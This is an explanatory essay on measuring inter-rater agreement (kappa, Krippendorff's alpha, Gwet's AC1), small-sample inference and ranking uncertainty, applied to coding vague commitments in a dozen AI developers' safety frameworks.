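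Fleiss estimated chance agreement by pooling all the coders' codes, which assumes that they all guess at the same rates. *p*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each code's share of the total. In the example, 92 of the 120 codes are "vague", so *p*ₑ = (92/120)² + (28/120)² = 0.642 and the coefficient is again 0.44. It would differ more from Cohen's if A and B had used the codes at very different rates.

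**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, here 12/60 or 0.200. *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if the codes had nothing to do with the commitments, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it. One way to picture this is to put all 120 codes in a bag and draw two without putting the first one back. The probability that they differ is:

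*D*ₑ = (2 × 92 × 28) / (120 × 119) = 0.361

α = 1 − 0.200/0.361 = 0.45

Alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, ignores which coder assigned each code. It calculates chance agreement by drawing pairs of codes without replacement, which raises the result slightly, from 0.441 to 0.446. Gwet's chapter questions whether anyone has shown a need for this adjustment, but it has little effect with 60 commitments. Subtracting chance agreement has a much larger effect. In Krippendorff's simplest illustration, two observers agree on six of ten items, and alpha is only 0.095.

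**Gwet's AC1**, which he set out in the 2008 paper, assumes that coders guess only some of the time. When a coder does guess, it is like flipping a fair coin. A chance agreement is therefore one in which at least one coder flipped a coin and the two codes happened to match, which occurs in half of such cases. The unknown quantity is how often coders flip. Gwet reasoned that an even spread of codes is a sign of heavy guessing, and he estimated the probability as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "vague" codes. Half of that is *p*ₑ:

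*p*ₑ = 2 × 0.767 × 0.233 = 0.358

AC1 = (0.800 − 0.358) / (1 − 0.358) = 0.69

With *q* codes instead of two, *p*ₑ is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the codes, divided by *q* − 1.

So the same 60 pairs of codes give 0.44, 0.45 or 0.69.

### The prevalence problem

The next table adds two more constructed cases. In all three, the coders disagree on 12 of 60 commitments, which gives 80% agreement. The third case adapts an example from Vach and Gerke to 60 commitments.

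| Both vague | Both specific | Disagreements | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 6 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 8 | 7 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 48 | 0 | 6 and 6 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.76 |

In the first case the coders use each code equally often, and the coefficients match. As "vague" becomes more common, kappa and alpha fall while AC1 rises.

Kappa and alpha fall across the three cases because prevalence, the share of units in a category, changes. Both measures compare the number of disagreements, which is 12 in every case, with the number expected by chance. When half the codes are "vague", chance would produce 30 disagreements. In the second case it would produce only 21.5, because two coders who both write "vague" most of the time will often match by chance. In the third it would produce 10.8, so the coders did slightly worse than chance.

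Gwet gives a more extreme case, in which two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait. The raters agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that kappa starts to fall despite high agreement once prevalence passes about 60%.

This will happen often in a study of vague commitments. For example, nearly all codes for the question of who acts may be "specified". If both coders marked all 60 commitments that way, percent agreement would be 100% and AC1 would be 1, but kappa and alpha would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Krippendorff's procedure evaluates one variable at a time, and a researcher should do the same by reporting agreement separately for each question in the codebook. An average over six questions could hide the one that coders can't answer.

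### Whether AC1 corrects the problem or hides it

Gwet regards the low values of kappa as an error in the coefficient. If two coders are each right 90% of the time, on vague and specific commitments alike, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of commitments whatever the mix. Kappa is 0.64 if half the commitments are truly specific, but Gwet's equations give about 0.25 if only 5% are, even though the coders are equally accurate in both cases. AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76. On this view, reporting only kappa makes coders look less reliable when the documents contain few specific commitments.

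Vach and Gerke think the low value is a warning, and that using AC1 removes it. In the last row of the table, the coders never agree that a commitment is specific. Their 80% agreement is the lowest possible given how often each of them says "vague", yet AC1 is still 0.76. This is because AC1 compares observed agreement with the probability that two independent coders would disagree. If both use "vague" at the same rate *p*, that probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as one code becomes more dominant. Vach and Gerke also aren't surprised that Gwet found AC1 less biased, because he measured bias against a "true" reliability that he had defined within his own model of guessing.

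If the coders who are right 90% of the time code 100 commitments, of which 5 are specific and 95 are vague, each coder will correctly mark about 4.5 as specific and wrongly mark about 9.5 more. About two-thirds of the "specific" codes will therefore be wrong, even though the coders are still right 90% of the time overall. Anyone who used these codes to find a developer's specific commitments would mostly find vague ones.

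*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), reports an experiment meant to settle the matter. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. They resampled 9,950 pairs of judgements into 384 coding sessions of 100 pairs each, varying the number of categories, the difficulty and the skew. They drew the bars so that people who guessed would choose between the two longest. They therefore assumed that lucky matches on the right bar were as common as matches on the wrong one, and took chance agreement to be twice the share of pairs that agreed on a wrong bar. They subtracted this from the total agreement to get true reliability.

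| Sessions | True reliability | Percent agreement | AC1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.555 | 0.685 | 0.600 | 0.241 |
| Codes split 50–50 | 0.550 | 0.688 | 0.592 | 0.374 |
| Codes split 99–1 | 0.560 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.045 |
| Hardest (a difference of one pixel) | 0.142 | 0.523 | 0.389 | 0.022 |

Skew barely changed true reliability but drove alpha close to zero. Kappa and Scott's pi behaved like alpha throughout. Percent agreement predicted true reliability best, explaining 84% of its variation, against 72% for AC1 and 31% for alpha, kappa and pi. These results favour Gwet and count against coefficients that were invented to improve on percent agreement.

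These results are weaker evidence for a study of vagueness. Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability by how often people guessed, much as Gwet did, so a coefficient that also responds to how well the data separate two categories was bound to do badly. Vague wording also has no known correct answer, whereas the lengths of the bars in their experiment were known. Because vagueness is hard to judge, the last row of the table is the most relevant. There, percent agreement was too high by 0.38 and AC1 by 0.25, while alpha was too low by 0.12. One step easier, with bars two pixels apart, AC1 was again the closest of the three. Zhao and colleagues ask for further experiments before anyone relies on theirs. Those experiments could include many other coefficients. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites one study in which 20 of them gave significantly different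 results on the same datasets, and another that compared nine by simulation.

Part of the disagreement is about what reliability means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that a reliability coefficient indicates how far coders agree. Krippendorff asks how far the resulting data "can be trusted to represent something worthy of analysis". Coders can agree often and still produce data that can't be used to tell one developer from another.

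A study of safety frameworks usually has to answer that second question, so kappa or alpha is the better main coefficient, and AC1 can be reported beside it. It also helps to look at each code separately. In the original example, the two coders used "specific" 28 times in total, and the other coder agreed in 16 of those cases (57%). They used "vague" 92 times, with agreement in 80 (87%). The coders recognise vague commitments fairly consistently but not specific ones, and no single coefficient could show this. If the researcher publishes the four counts (40, 8, 7 and 5), readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

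### Ordered levels, missing codes and extra coders

The formulas so far treat every disagreement as equally bad. On a scale such as silent, vague, partly specific and specific, a disagreement between "vague" and "specific" should count more than one between "vague" and "partly specific". Cohen's weighted kappa, published in 1968, and Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1, allow for this. Alpha does so by weighting each disagreement by the squared distance between the two levels. For ranked levels, the distance is the number of codes assigned to the levels between them, plus half the number assigned to the two levels themselves.

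Suppose two coders each use each of the four levels 15 times on 60 commitments and disagree on 12. In the first case, all the disagreements are between adjacent levels, with six between silent and vague and six between partly specific and specific. In the second, they are all two levels apart, with six between silent and partly specific and six between vague and specific. If the researcher ignores the order of the levels, alpha is 0.74 in both cases. With ordinal weights, it is 0.92 in the first and 0.68 in the second, because a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one.

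These weights make sense only if the order of the categories does. Silence belongs at the bottom if the scale measures how much an outsider can learn from a document, but it isn't an extreme form of vagueness. When one coder marks a deadline as silent and the other marks it as vague, one of them has found wording that the other missed or thought irrelevant. The ordinal formula gives this serious disagreement the smallest weight. A safer approach is to calculate one alpha for whether the coders found any wording, and a second, ordinal alpha for how specific the wording is, treating "silent" as a missing code in the second.

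Alpha can be calculated when some codes are missing because it compares codes in pairs. Each code is compared with the other codes for the same commitment, and those comparisons share a total weight of one. A commitment that four people coded therefore counts as four codes, although it contains six pairs of coders. A commitment with only one code is excluded. Krippendorff gives an example with four observers and 12 units, in which 7 of the 48 possible codes are missing. He excludes one more code because it is the only one for its unit, which leaves 40. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as labels and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, which means that the observers' disagreements were mostly small.

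Alpha can be calculated with some codes missing, which is useful when, for example, one coder has advised Anthropic and should not judge its framework. Fleiss's formula requires the same number of codes for every commitment, so the researcher would have to discard either Anthropic's commitments or all of that coder's codes. But skipping commitments because they are hard can inflate alpha. If one coder in the 60-commitment example had left six of the 12 disputed commitments blank for this reason, alpha would have risen from 0.45 to about 0.66. Coders should therefore have to choose a code even when unsure, and can flag their doubt in a separate column. "Not applicable" should count as a code rather than a blank, since deciding that a question doesn't apply is a judgement on which coders can differ.

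### The usual cut-offs

Content analysts who follow Krippendorff generally rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. Researchers in medicine and psychology more often use the labels for kappa that Landis and Koch published in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

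Neither set of numbers follows from a theory. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Krippendorff's figures reflect a choice about how much risk to accept, and the sensible minimum rises with the harm a wrong conclusion would do. A student looking for patterns across frameworks can accept more error than a regulator who wants to fine a company.

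People who apply the cut-offs mechanically would reach conflicting conclusions about the original example. Its kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate" agreement, but its alpha of 0.45 means discarding the data. Its AC1 of 0.69 would be "substantial" on kappa's scale, but that scale doesn't suit AC1, which is higher than kappa on the same data whenever the coders use the codes at similar rates. Both Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warn against using kappa's labels for AC1, but the practice is common. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which the paper calls moderate, and an AC1 of 0.757, which it calls substantial. A researcher can therefore get a more favourable label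 by choosing the coefficient after seeing the results.

A fixed cut-off is also stricter for questions where one code is much more common than the other. If coders use the two codes equally often, they can disagree on 10 of 60 commitments and still have an alpha above 0.667. If 92 of their 120 codes are "vague", as in the example, they can disagree on only six.

*Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) proposes deriving thresholds from the task instead. The researchers averaged three experts' measurements from a video into a reference set of 300 values, then added different mixtures of systematic and random error to simulate 4,900 evaluators. This let them see how much error corresponded to a given level of agreement.

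A rougher version of the idea needs no simulation. In the 60-commitment example, the coders agreed that 40 commitments were vague and disputed 12, so the vague share could be anything from 67% to 87%, depending on who was right. Suppose each developer's share is uncertain by about this much. A claim that one developer is vaguer than another by 30 percentage points would then hold under most ways of settling the disputes, though not under the one least favorable to it. The uncertainty is too large to support a claim of a 5-point gap. These ranges don't include the separate margin of error from having so few commitments.

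### What agreement cannot show

Two coders can agree because they made the same mistake. If both overlook the footnote in which Anthropic calls its way of tracking Effective Compute an open research question, both will mark the threshold that depends on it as specified, and every coefficient will count this shared error as agreement.

Two people can agree on a wrong answer even when they are only judging bars on a screen. The chance agreement in Zhao and colleagues' experiment averaged 13%, which on their definition means that both people chose the same wrong bar in about 6.5% of pairs. In the hardest sessions the figure was 19%. Those people were guessing separately, and coders who share a trainer, a codebook and an opinion of Anthropic have more reasons to make the same mistake. Most teams review only the disagreements, so shared mistakes are the ones they are least likely to find. A researcher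 can test for them by including a few cases with clear answers, such as xAI's limit on MASK, or by asking someone who knows the frameworks well to check a sample on which the coders agreed.

Low agreement can also mislead. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues challenge the usual view that coders must agree before their codes can be valid. They argue that this view assumes each text has one correct classification, when some texts support more than one reading. Google DeepMind's condition about facilitating safe AI is such a text, because it could count as a trigger or an escape clause. A codebook rule tells coders which category to use, but the sentence remains just as ambiguous.

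Coders can disagree about whether a commitment is vague or about whether a particular action would fulfill it. If they can't agree whether Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards" is vague, the codebook probably needs work. If they all call it vague but can't agree whether adding an output filter would keep the promise, their disagreement shows that the promise is vague. A researcher could test for this by giving coders a few realistic cases for each commitment and asking whether the developer had kept its word. Low agreement on those answers would be a finding about the framework, so it would be a mistake to train the coders to agree.

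### Discussing cases until coders agree

Many teams use consensus coding, in which coders discuss each disagreement and settle on one code. If one coder missed a footnote, discussion quickly fixes the error. Consensus coding also produces one final code for each commitment, which a study needs in order to count anything.

The final codes, however, don't show where the coders first disagreed. After the meeting, the coders in the example agree on all 60 commitments, and kappa is 1. That kappa is not evidence of reliability, because the procedure guarantees it. If the researcher publishes only the final codes, readers can't tell the 48 commitments that both coders judged alike from the 12 they had to discuss, and another team that tries to repeat the study won't know where to expect disagreement.

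Coders can also reach consensus on the worse reading. A junior coder may give way to the professor who wrote the codebook, or the more talkative person may prevail. If A wins all 12 arguments, the "consensus" codes are just A's codes, and the second coder has only made them look checked. Conferring while still coding is worse, because the coders then never produce two independent sets of codes.

The remedy takes almost no extra work. The researcher locks both sets of codes before the coders discuss them, calculates the coefficients from those codes, and only then holds the meeting. *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, a study in which two experts graded chatbots' answers, reports the experts' agreement before consensus. They gave the same grade to 91.0% of 324 answers and never differed by more than one point, with a kappa of 0.804 and a weighted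 kappa of 0.827.

For safety frameworks, the researcher should also record who changed each code and why. A reason such as "missed the definition in Appendix C" shows that the original code was a mistake, while "persuaded by A" does not. If the coders still disagree after discussion, a third coder can decide, or the researcher can leave the commitment marked as disputed and report the results with it counted each way.

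## What can be inferred from so few documents

Suppose two coders check twelve frameworks for one promise, such as an outside audit, and mark it "present" or "absent" in each. If they agree that it is absent from ten and present in one, and disagree about the last, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.63. If they agree that it is absent from eleven and disagree about the last, alpha is 0. They agree on 11 of 12 frameworks (92%) in both cases, and the change in alpha comes from a single framework.

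Alpha is low in the second case because one code is rare, but it is also unstable. If the coder who wrote "present" switches to "absent", all 24 codes are identical and alpha is undefined. If the other coder switches instead, alpha is 1. With so few documents, a researcher should publish the codes and not rely on a coefficient for a single criterion.

Percent agreement is steadier but still imprecise. If the coders agree on 10 of 12 frameworks (83%), the 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works fairly well for proportions in small samples, is about 55% to 95%. The same codebook could produce agreement on little more than half of similar documents, or on nearly all of them. If the coders had agreed on 100 of 120 documents, the interval would be about 76% to 89%.

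### Intervals and sample sizes for alpha

Nobody has an exact formula for how much alpha varies from sample to sample, so researchers usually estimate it with a bootstrap. They draw units at random from their data, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculate alpha. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, use the bootstrap to assess the reliability of five observers' ratings of the tone of 40 newspaper articles. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated risk that the true value is below 0.70 is about 1%, and the risk that it is below 0.80 is about 95%, so whether the ratings are reliable enough depends on the minimum a researcher chooses.

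That interval is probably too narrow, because the method draws pairs of codes instead of whole articles and doesn't recalculate the disagreement expected by chance. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tried the method on simulated sets of 100 units, and its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 60% of the time. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package, reports 74%. Zapf and colleagues got much better results by drawing whole units with all their codes. This worked well with 200 units and less well with 50, the smallest number they tried. They advise against formulas that assume a large sample, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats that advice.

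The confidence interval for alpha can be wide even with 50 units. When four pathologists classified 50 breast cancer biopsies by oestrogen receptor score, their agreement was 96% and alpha was 0.88, but the interval ran from 0.66, just under Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, to 1.00.

Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, reanalyses Krippendorff's example, described earlier, of four observers and twelve units. For its alpha of 0.743, the customary bootstrap gives an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Hughes recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one unit at a time and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the twelve results. With a slightly different estimate of alpha, 0.76, the jackknife gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.95. Removing a single unit, to which the four observers gave four different codes, raises the customary alpha from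 0.743 to 0.86.

The jackknife is the better choice for a dozen documents, but Hughes could confirm only for numerical data that its intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. For categories such as "vague" and "specific", the true value of alpha has no precise definition.

Researchers can also work out in advance how many units they need. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual page for text-analysis software, gives figures that Krippendorff calculated for two coders. With four equally common codes, they need 139 units to show at the 5% level that alpha is at least 0.800, and 81 to show that it is at least 0.667. The formula behind these figures is:

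*N* = 2*z*² × [(1 + α)(3 − α) / (4*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − α)) − α]

Here α is the minimum acceptable alpha, *p* is the share of the rarest code, and *z* is 1.645 for the 5% level. If the rarest code makes up only 5% of the total, the requirements rise to about 560 and 329 units. Twelve documents are far too few to meet them, or to meet the manual's rule of thumb that each code should produce at least five agreements by chance. Two coders who each used "present" half the time would match on it by chance in only three of twelve frameworks on average.

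### Why coding more sentences helps less than it seems

Coding sentences instead of whole documents usually doesn't solve the problem. Twelve documents of 50 sentences each would give a researcher 600 units, enough for the formula even when one code is rare, but the formula assumes that the units are independent. Sentences from the same framework usually aren't, because the same people wrote them, the same lawyers checked them, and a company that likes "as appropriate" will use it repeatedly.

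The intraclass correlation measures how alike the sentences in one document are. It is the variation between documents divided by the total variation. At 0, two sentences from Amazon's framework are no more alike than one from Amazon's and one from Meta's. At 1, every sentence in a document gets the same code. The design effect then shows how much this similarity inflates the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent sentences:

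design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of sentences per document and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With 50 sentences per document and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. Dividing 600 by 10.8 gives an effective sample size of about 56, so the 600 sentences carry about as much information as 56 independent ones.

| Sentences coded per document | Total | Effective sample size |
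|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 43 |
| 50 | 600 | 56 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 58 |
| No limit | No limit | 60 |

Most of the information comes from the first few sentences coded in each document. Coding 1,200 sentences from the same documents instead of 600 adds about as much information as two independent sentences would. Suppose 40% of the 600 sentences are vague. A researcher who ignored the clustering of sentences within documents would report a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, when the right figure is about 13.

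The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. The effective sample size would be 174 at a correlation of 0.05 and 24 at 0.5. A researcher can estimate the correlation from the codes, but only roughly, because the estimate depends on differences between just twelve documents.

Disagreements between coders cluster too. A coder who misses a term's definition in Anthropic's appendix will probably repeat the mistake in every commitment that uses that term. If disagreements were as clustered as vagueness is in this example, 600 sentences would still be too few to show that alpha is at least 0.667.

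The bootstrap should draw whole documents rather than sentences. Each round picks twelve documents at random, with replacement, from the original twelve and keeps all their sentences and codes, so Amazon's framework might appear twice and Meta's not at all. If the researcher drew 600 separate sentences instead, nearly every round would contain some of each developer's text, and the results would vary too little between rounds.

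Drawing whole documents doesn't fully solve the problem. An average round contains only about eight different frameworks, and Hughes shows that so much duplication makes the intervals too narrow. In the opening example, where the coders agree on ten absences and one presence, alpha would be 1 in about 24% of rounds, 0 or slightly less in another 24%, and undefined in 11%. The resulting interval runs from about −0.1 to 1, so it rules out almost nothing.

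### Whether sampling error applies at all

One could object that the twelve frameworks are the whole population rather than a sample, so no unread documents could change the result.

The objection is correct but limited. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses a population of six units with an average of 0.417. A researcher who sees all six values can calculate the average, while one who sees only three has to consider how far the other three could move it. The standard formula for sampling error accounts for this by multiplying the error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *n* is the number of units observed and *N* is the size of the population, so the error is zero when *n* equals *N*.

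But a result such as "Amazon's framework is vaguer than Anthropic's" is uncertain in at least three ways, and the objection addresses only one of them.

Coder error remains even when every document is read, because other people might code the same twelve texts differently. Hayes and Krippendorff attribute the variation in alpha partly to which units are in the data and partly to the coders' judgements, and reading every document removes only the first source. In the opening example, nobody knows whether one or two frameworks contain the promise.

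The scores also depend on the choice of criteria and weights. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators and grades from A to F. Another team could defend a different list, and reading more frameworks wouldn't show which list is best. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that compare countries, accepts that there is no objective way to set weights and says the process should be transparent instead.

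The objection removes one kind of uncertainty, about future versions, and only for a researcher who makes no claim about them. A claim such as "40% of the sentences in the twelve current frameworks are vague" needs no allowance for sampling, so the design effect of 10.8 doesn't apply to it. But "frontier developers tend to write vague commitments" describes how developers behave, including in documents they haven't written yet. Readers often want the broader claim, partly because individual versions don't last. Soon after Stelling and colleagues' assessment closed, for example, Anthropic replaced the version they had scored.

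Some statisticians would assess the broader claim by treating the twelve frameworks as a random draw from all the frameworks that such companies might have written. They could then calculate the usual confidence intervals, but no such draw took place, and companies will write future versions in response to new laws and incidents. Such an interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty a researcher should report.

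Claims about causes involve another uncertainty, which remains even when the researcher has read every document. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) calls it design-based uncertainty. It arises because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same unit under different conditions. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) gives the example of a grocery store with records of every purchase by every shopper. An economist studying the effect of, say, a discount would still not see what the shoppers who received it would have bought without it. Similarly, a researcher who asks whether California's law made frameworks vaguer cannot read the frameworks as they would have been without the law.

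### Exact tests

Many statistical tests rely on approximations that need large samples. An exact test instead counts every possible outcome, so it can be used on very small sets.

The sign test is the simplest test for changes between versions. For each developer, the researcher records only whether the new version is vaguer or clearer than the old one. If vagueness had no overall tendency to rise or fall, the two results would be equally likely, and the probability that all *n* new versions were vaguer would be (1/2)ⁿ. A two-sided test doubles this, because it would have been just as surprising if all of them were clearer.

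If all six of six new versions are vaguer, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If all five of five are vaguer, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, so a study of five developers can't get a result below the threshold however much vaguer their frameworks become. With twelve developers, the p-value is still below the threshold with two exceptions (p = 0.039) but not with three (p = 0.146).

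Only seven developers currently have more than one labelled version. If all seven had moved in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.016, but a single exception would raise it to 0.125. Developers with no change in vagueness drop out of the test, so six moves in one direction and one tie would give 0.031. Anthropic's nine versions don't help much, because one company made all eight revisions. Together they should count as one direction, such as the change from the first version to the latest.

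Exact tests can also compare groups. Suppose a researcher predicts, before coding anything, that xAI and Magic will have the two least vague frameworks because they are the only developers that rely on numerical benchmarks. Twelve developers form 66 possible pairs, so the probability of the prediction coming true by chance is 1 in 66, or about 0.015. A researcher who noticed the pattern only after coding couldn't use that figure, because some pair always comes first and second, and most pairs have something in common.

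These tests are still meaningful when the documents are the whole population, because they compare the results with a chance process rather than with unread documents. But a researcher who only wants to report that six of six new versions were vaguer doesn't need a p-value.

### Developers that copy one another

The sign test assumes that developers change their documents independently of one another, which is hard to defend for safety frameworks. Most of the companies were fulfilling the same Seoul commitments, and all the others could read Anthropic's framework before writing their own. When one company replaces a numerical limit with "appropriate safeguards", its competitors can see the change and may feel free to do the same. A new law could also lead several companies to revise their frameworks in the same month, on advice from lawyers who read the same statute.

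Copying between developers can raise a p-value a lot. Suppose six developers all publish vaguer versions of their frameworks, but they form three pairs and the second company in each pair copies the first. Only three of the decisions are independent, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, instead of 0.031. If one company led and the other five copied it, the p-value would be 1. It would still be true that all six frameworks became vaguer, but this would be much weaker evidence that developers generally tend to write vaguer frameworks.

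Copying also affects estimates of reliability, because Hayes and Krippendorff require the units to be independent. If three frameworks contain nearly the same sentence about notifying governments, coders who agree on how to code it in one framework will also agree in the other two.

A researcher can look for shared wording and treat developers that seem to have copied one another as one group. But developers can copy an idea without its wording, and two developers can use the same phrase because they both took it from a regulator. Because the grouping is a judgement, it makes sense to report the p-value with and without it.

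### Remedies and their costs

**Coding every unit twice.** Researchers with thousands of texts usually have a second coder code only a sample. With twelve frameworks, that sample would be too small. If they contain 600 commitments, a tenth is 60, fewer than the 81 that two coders need to show an alpha of at least 0.667. Coding everything twice also reveals every commitment on which the coders disagree, so the researcher can test whether a conclusion depends on those cases. At three minutes per commitment, a second coder adds 30 hours of work. This is probably the best use of a small budget, though it doesn't address the choice of criteria.

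**Using more coders.** If coders are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of three will be right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%. The gain is smaller when they tend to make the same mistakes. Extra coders also don't make up for having few documents. Zapf and colleagues found that confidence intervals were less accurate with three coders than with five, but going from five to ten made little difference. With very few units, extra coders can make the customary alpha less accurate. It tends to be too low, and in Hughes's simulations the error reached almost 10% with 16 units and four coders, and about 30% with four units and 16 coders.

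**Reporting ranges of ranks.** The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index with different indicators, weights and aggregation methods, then reporting each country's rank with its uncertainty bounds. The scores that Stelling and colleagues published allow a simple version of this. Their overall score is the average of four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The table shows how the ranks change when one dimension is left out or only one is counted. Tied developers share the higher place.

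| Developer | Overall score | Rank | Range with one dimension left out | Range on single dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| G42 | 24% | 3 | 3–5 | 2–6 |
| Meta | 21% | 4 | 3–6 | 2–9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 5 | 3–6 | 3–10 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 6 | 4–9 | 3–10 |
| Amazon | 18% | 6 | 6–7 | 6–9 |
| xAI | 16% | 8 | 5–9 | 3–12 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 8 | 7–9 | 5–10 |
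| Magic | 11% | 10 | 10–11 | 8–11 |
| Naver | 10% | 11 | 10–12 | 7–11 |
| Cohere | 8% | 12 | 11–12 | 9–12 |

Anthropic and OpenAI stay in the first two places whichever dimension is left out, and Magic, Naver and Cohere stay in the last three. The order in between is much less stable. Microsoft, for example, is fourth without risk identification and ninth without risk treatment. The published scores are rounded, so some companies with nearly equal scores could swap places.

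These ranges reflect only the choice of weights. To include errors in the scores, the researcher also needs to estimate their size, which takes at least two independent scores for each developer. In education, where statisticians can estimate these errors, the ranges are often wide. *csranks* (2024) calculates that the United Kingdom's true rank in an international mathematics test could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) explains that estimates are most likely to put units in the wrong order when their true values are close together, as they may well be for Microsoft and Amazon. The main drawback of reporting ranges is that they disappoint readers, but "between third and twelfth" is a fair summary of how much xAI's rank depends on the dimension.

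**Modelling each coder's strictness.** Some coders call more commitments vague than others do. A statistical model can estimate this tendency and adjust for it:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* + *s*

where *p* is the probability that a given coder marks a given commitment as vague, *v* is the vagueness of the commitment and *s* is the strictness of the coder. The model learns about the difference in strictness only from commitments on which coders disagree. In the 60-commitment example used earlier to compare coefficients, A alone wrote "vague" seven times and B alone did so five times. The estimated odds that A calls a commitment vague are therefore 7/5, or 1.4, times B's. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.4, so after 60 commitments the researcher still can't tell which coder is stricter.

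The model also works only if coders score the same texts. If A codes only Anthropic's framework and B codes only Amazon's, a high score for Amazon could mean that the text is vague or that B is strict, and no calculation can separate the two. The scoring by Stelling and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, because one researcher initially scored three dimensions and another scored risk governance, before two colleagues reviewed all the scores. Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, while risk identification scores range from 7% to 32%, so governance affects the ranking more even though the dimensions have equal weight. The frameworks may really differ more on governance, or the second researcher may have used more of the scale.

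Zapf and colleagues mention alternatives, including latent class models, but warn that they take more statistical expertise. A latent class model assumes that each commitment is really either vague or specific and estimates how often each coder gets each type wrong. With two coders, the model has five unknowns, which are the true share of vague commitments and two error rates per coder. The data provide only three independent numbers, because the counts for the four possible combinations of codes must add up to the total. So the model can't be estimated without further assumptions. With three coders, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough if the coders' mistakes are independent.

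## A hand-built vagueness score for twenty privacy policies

The closest precedent for scoring vagueness in a dozen safety frameworks comes from consumer privacy law. In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) scored the privacy policies of 20 American companies to test whether regulated companies write more clearly. Although the title refers to ambiguity, they mostly measured vagueness.

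Reidenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies write vaguely. Sometimes a practice varies, as when a shop collects data from some customers but not others. The shop could fix the wording by describing each case separately. In other cases, a company wants room for practices it hasn't adopted yet. The researchers call this inaccurate at best and misleading at worst.

### Sorting the vague terms

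Three researchers marked the vague terms in five policies and grouped them into four categories. They then looked for terms that didn't fit these categories in 15 policies, five each from shops, telecommunications companies and job sites. They read each policy first as a whole and then statement by statement.

| Category | Examples | Share of vague terms |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "as needed", "as appropriate", "depending" | 7.2% |
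| Generalisation | "generally", "typically", "mostly" | 3.6% |
| Modality | "may", "might", "could", "likely" | 70.6% |
| Numeric quantifier | "some", "certain", "most" | 18.6% |

The counts in their appendix add up to 1,156 terms, of which 816 are modal. Most of these would count as discretionary language in a safety framework. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) applies the same categories to two versions of Facebook's policy. Modality was again the most common category, appearing in close to 45% of the information flows described in each version.

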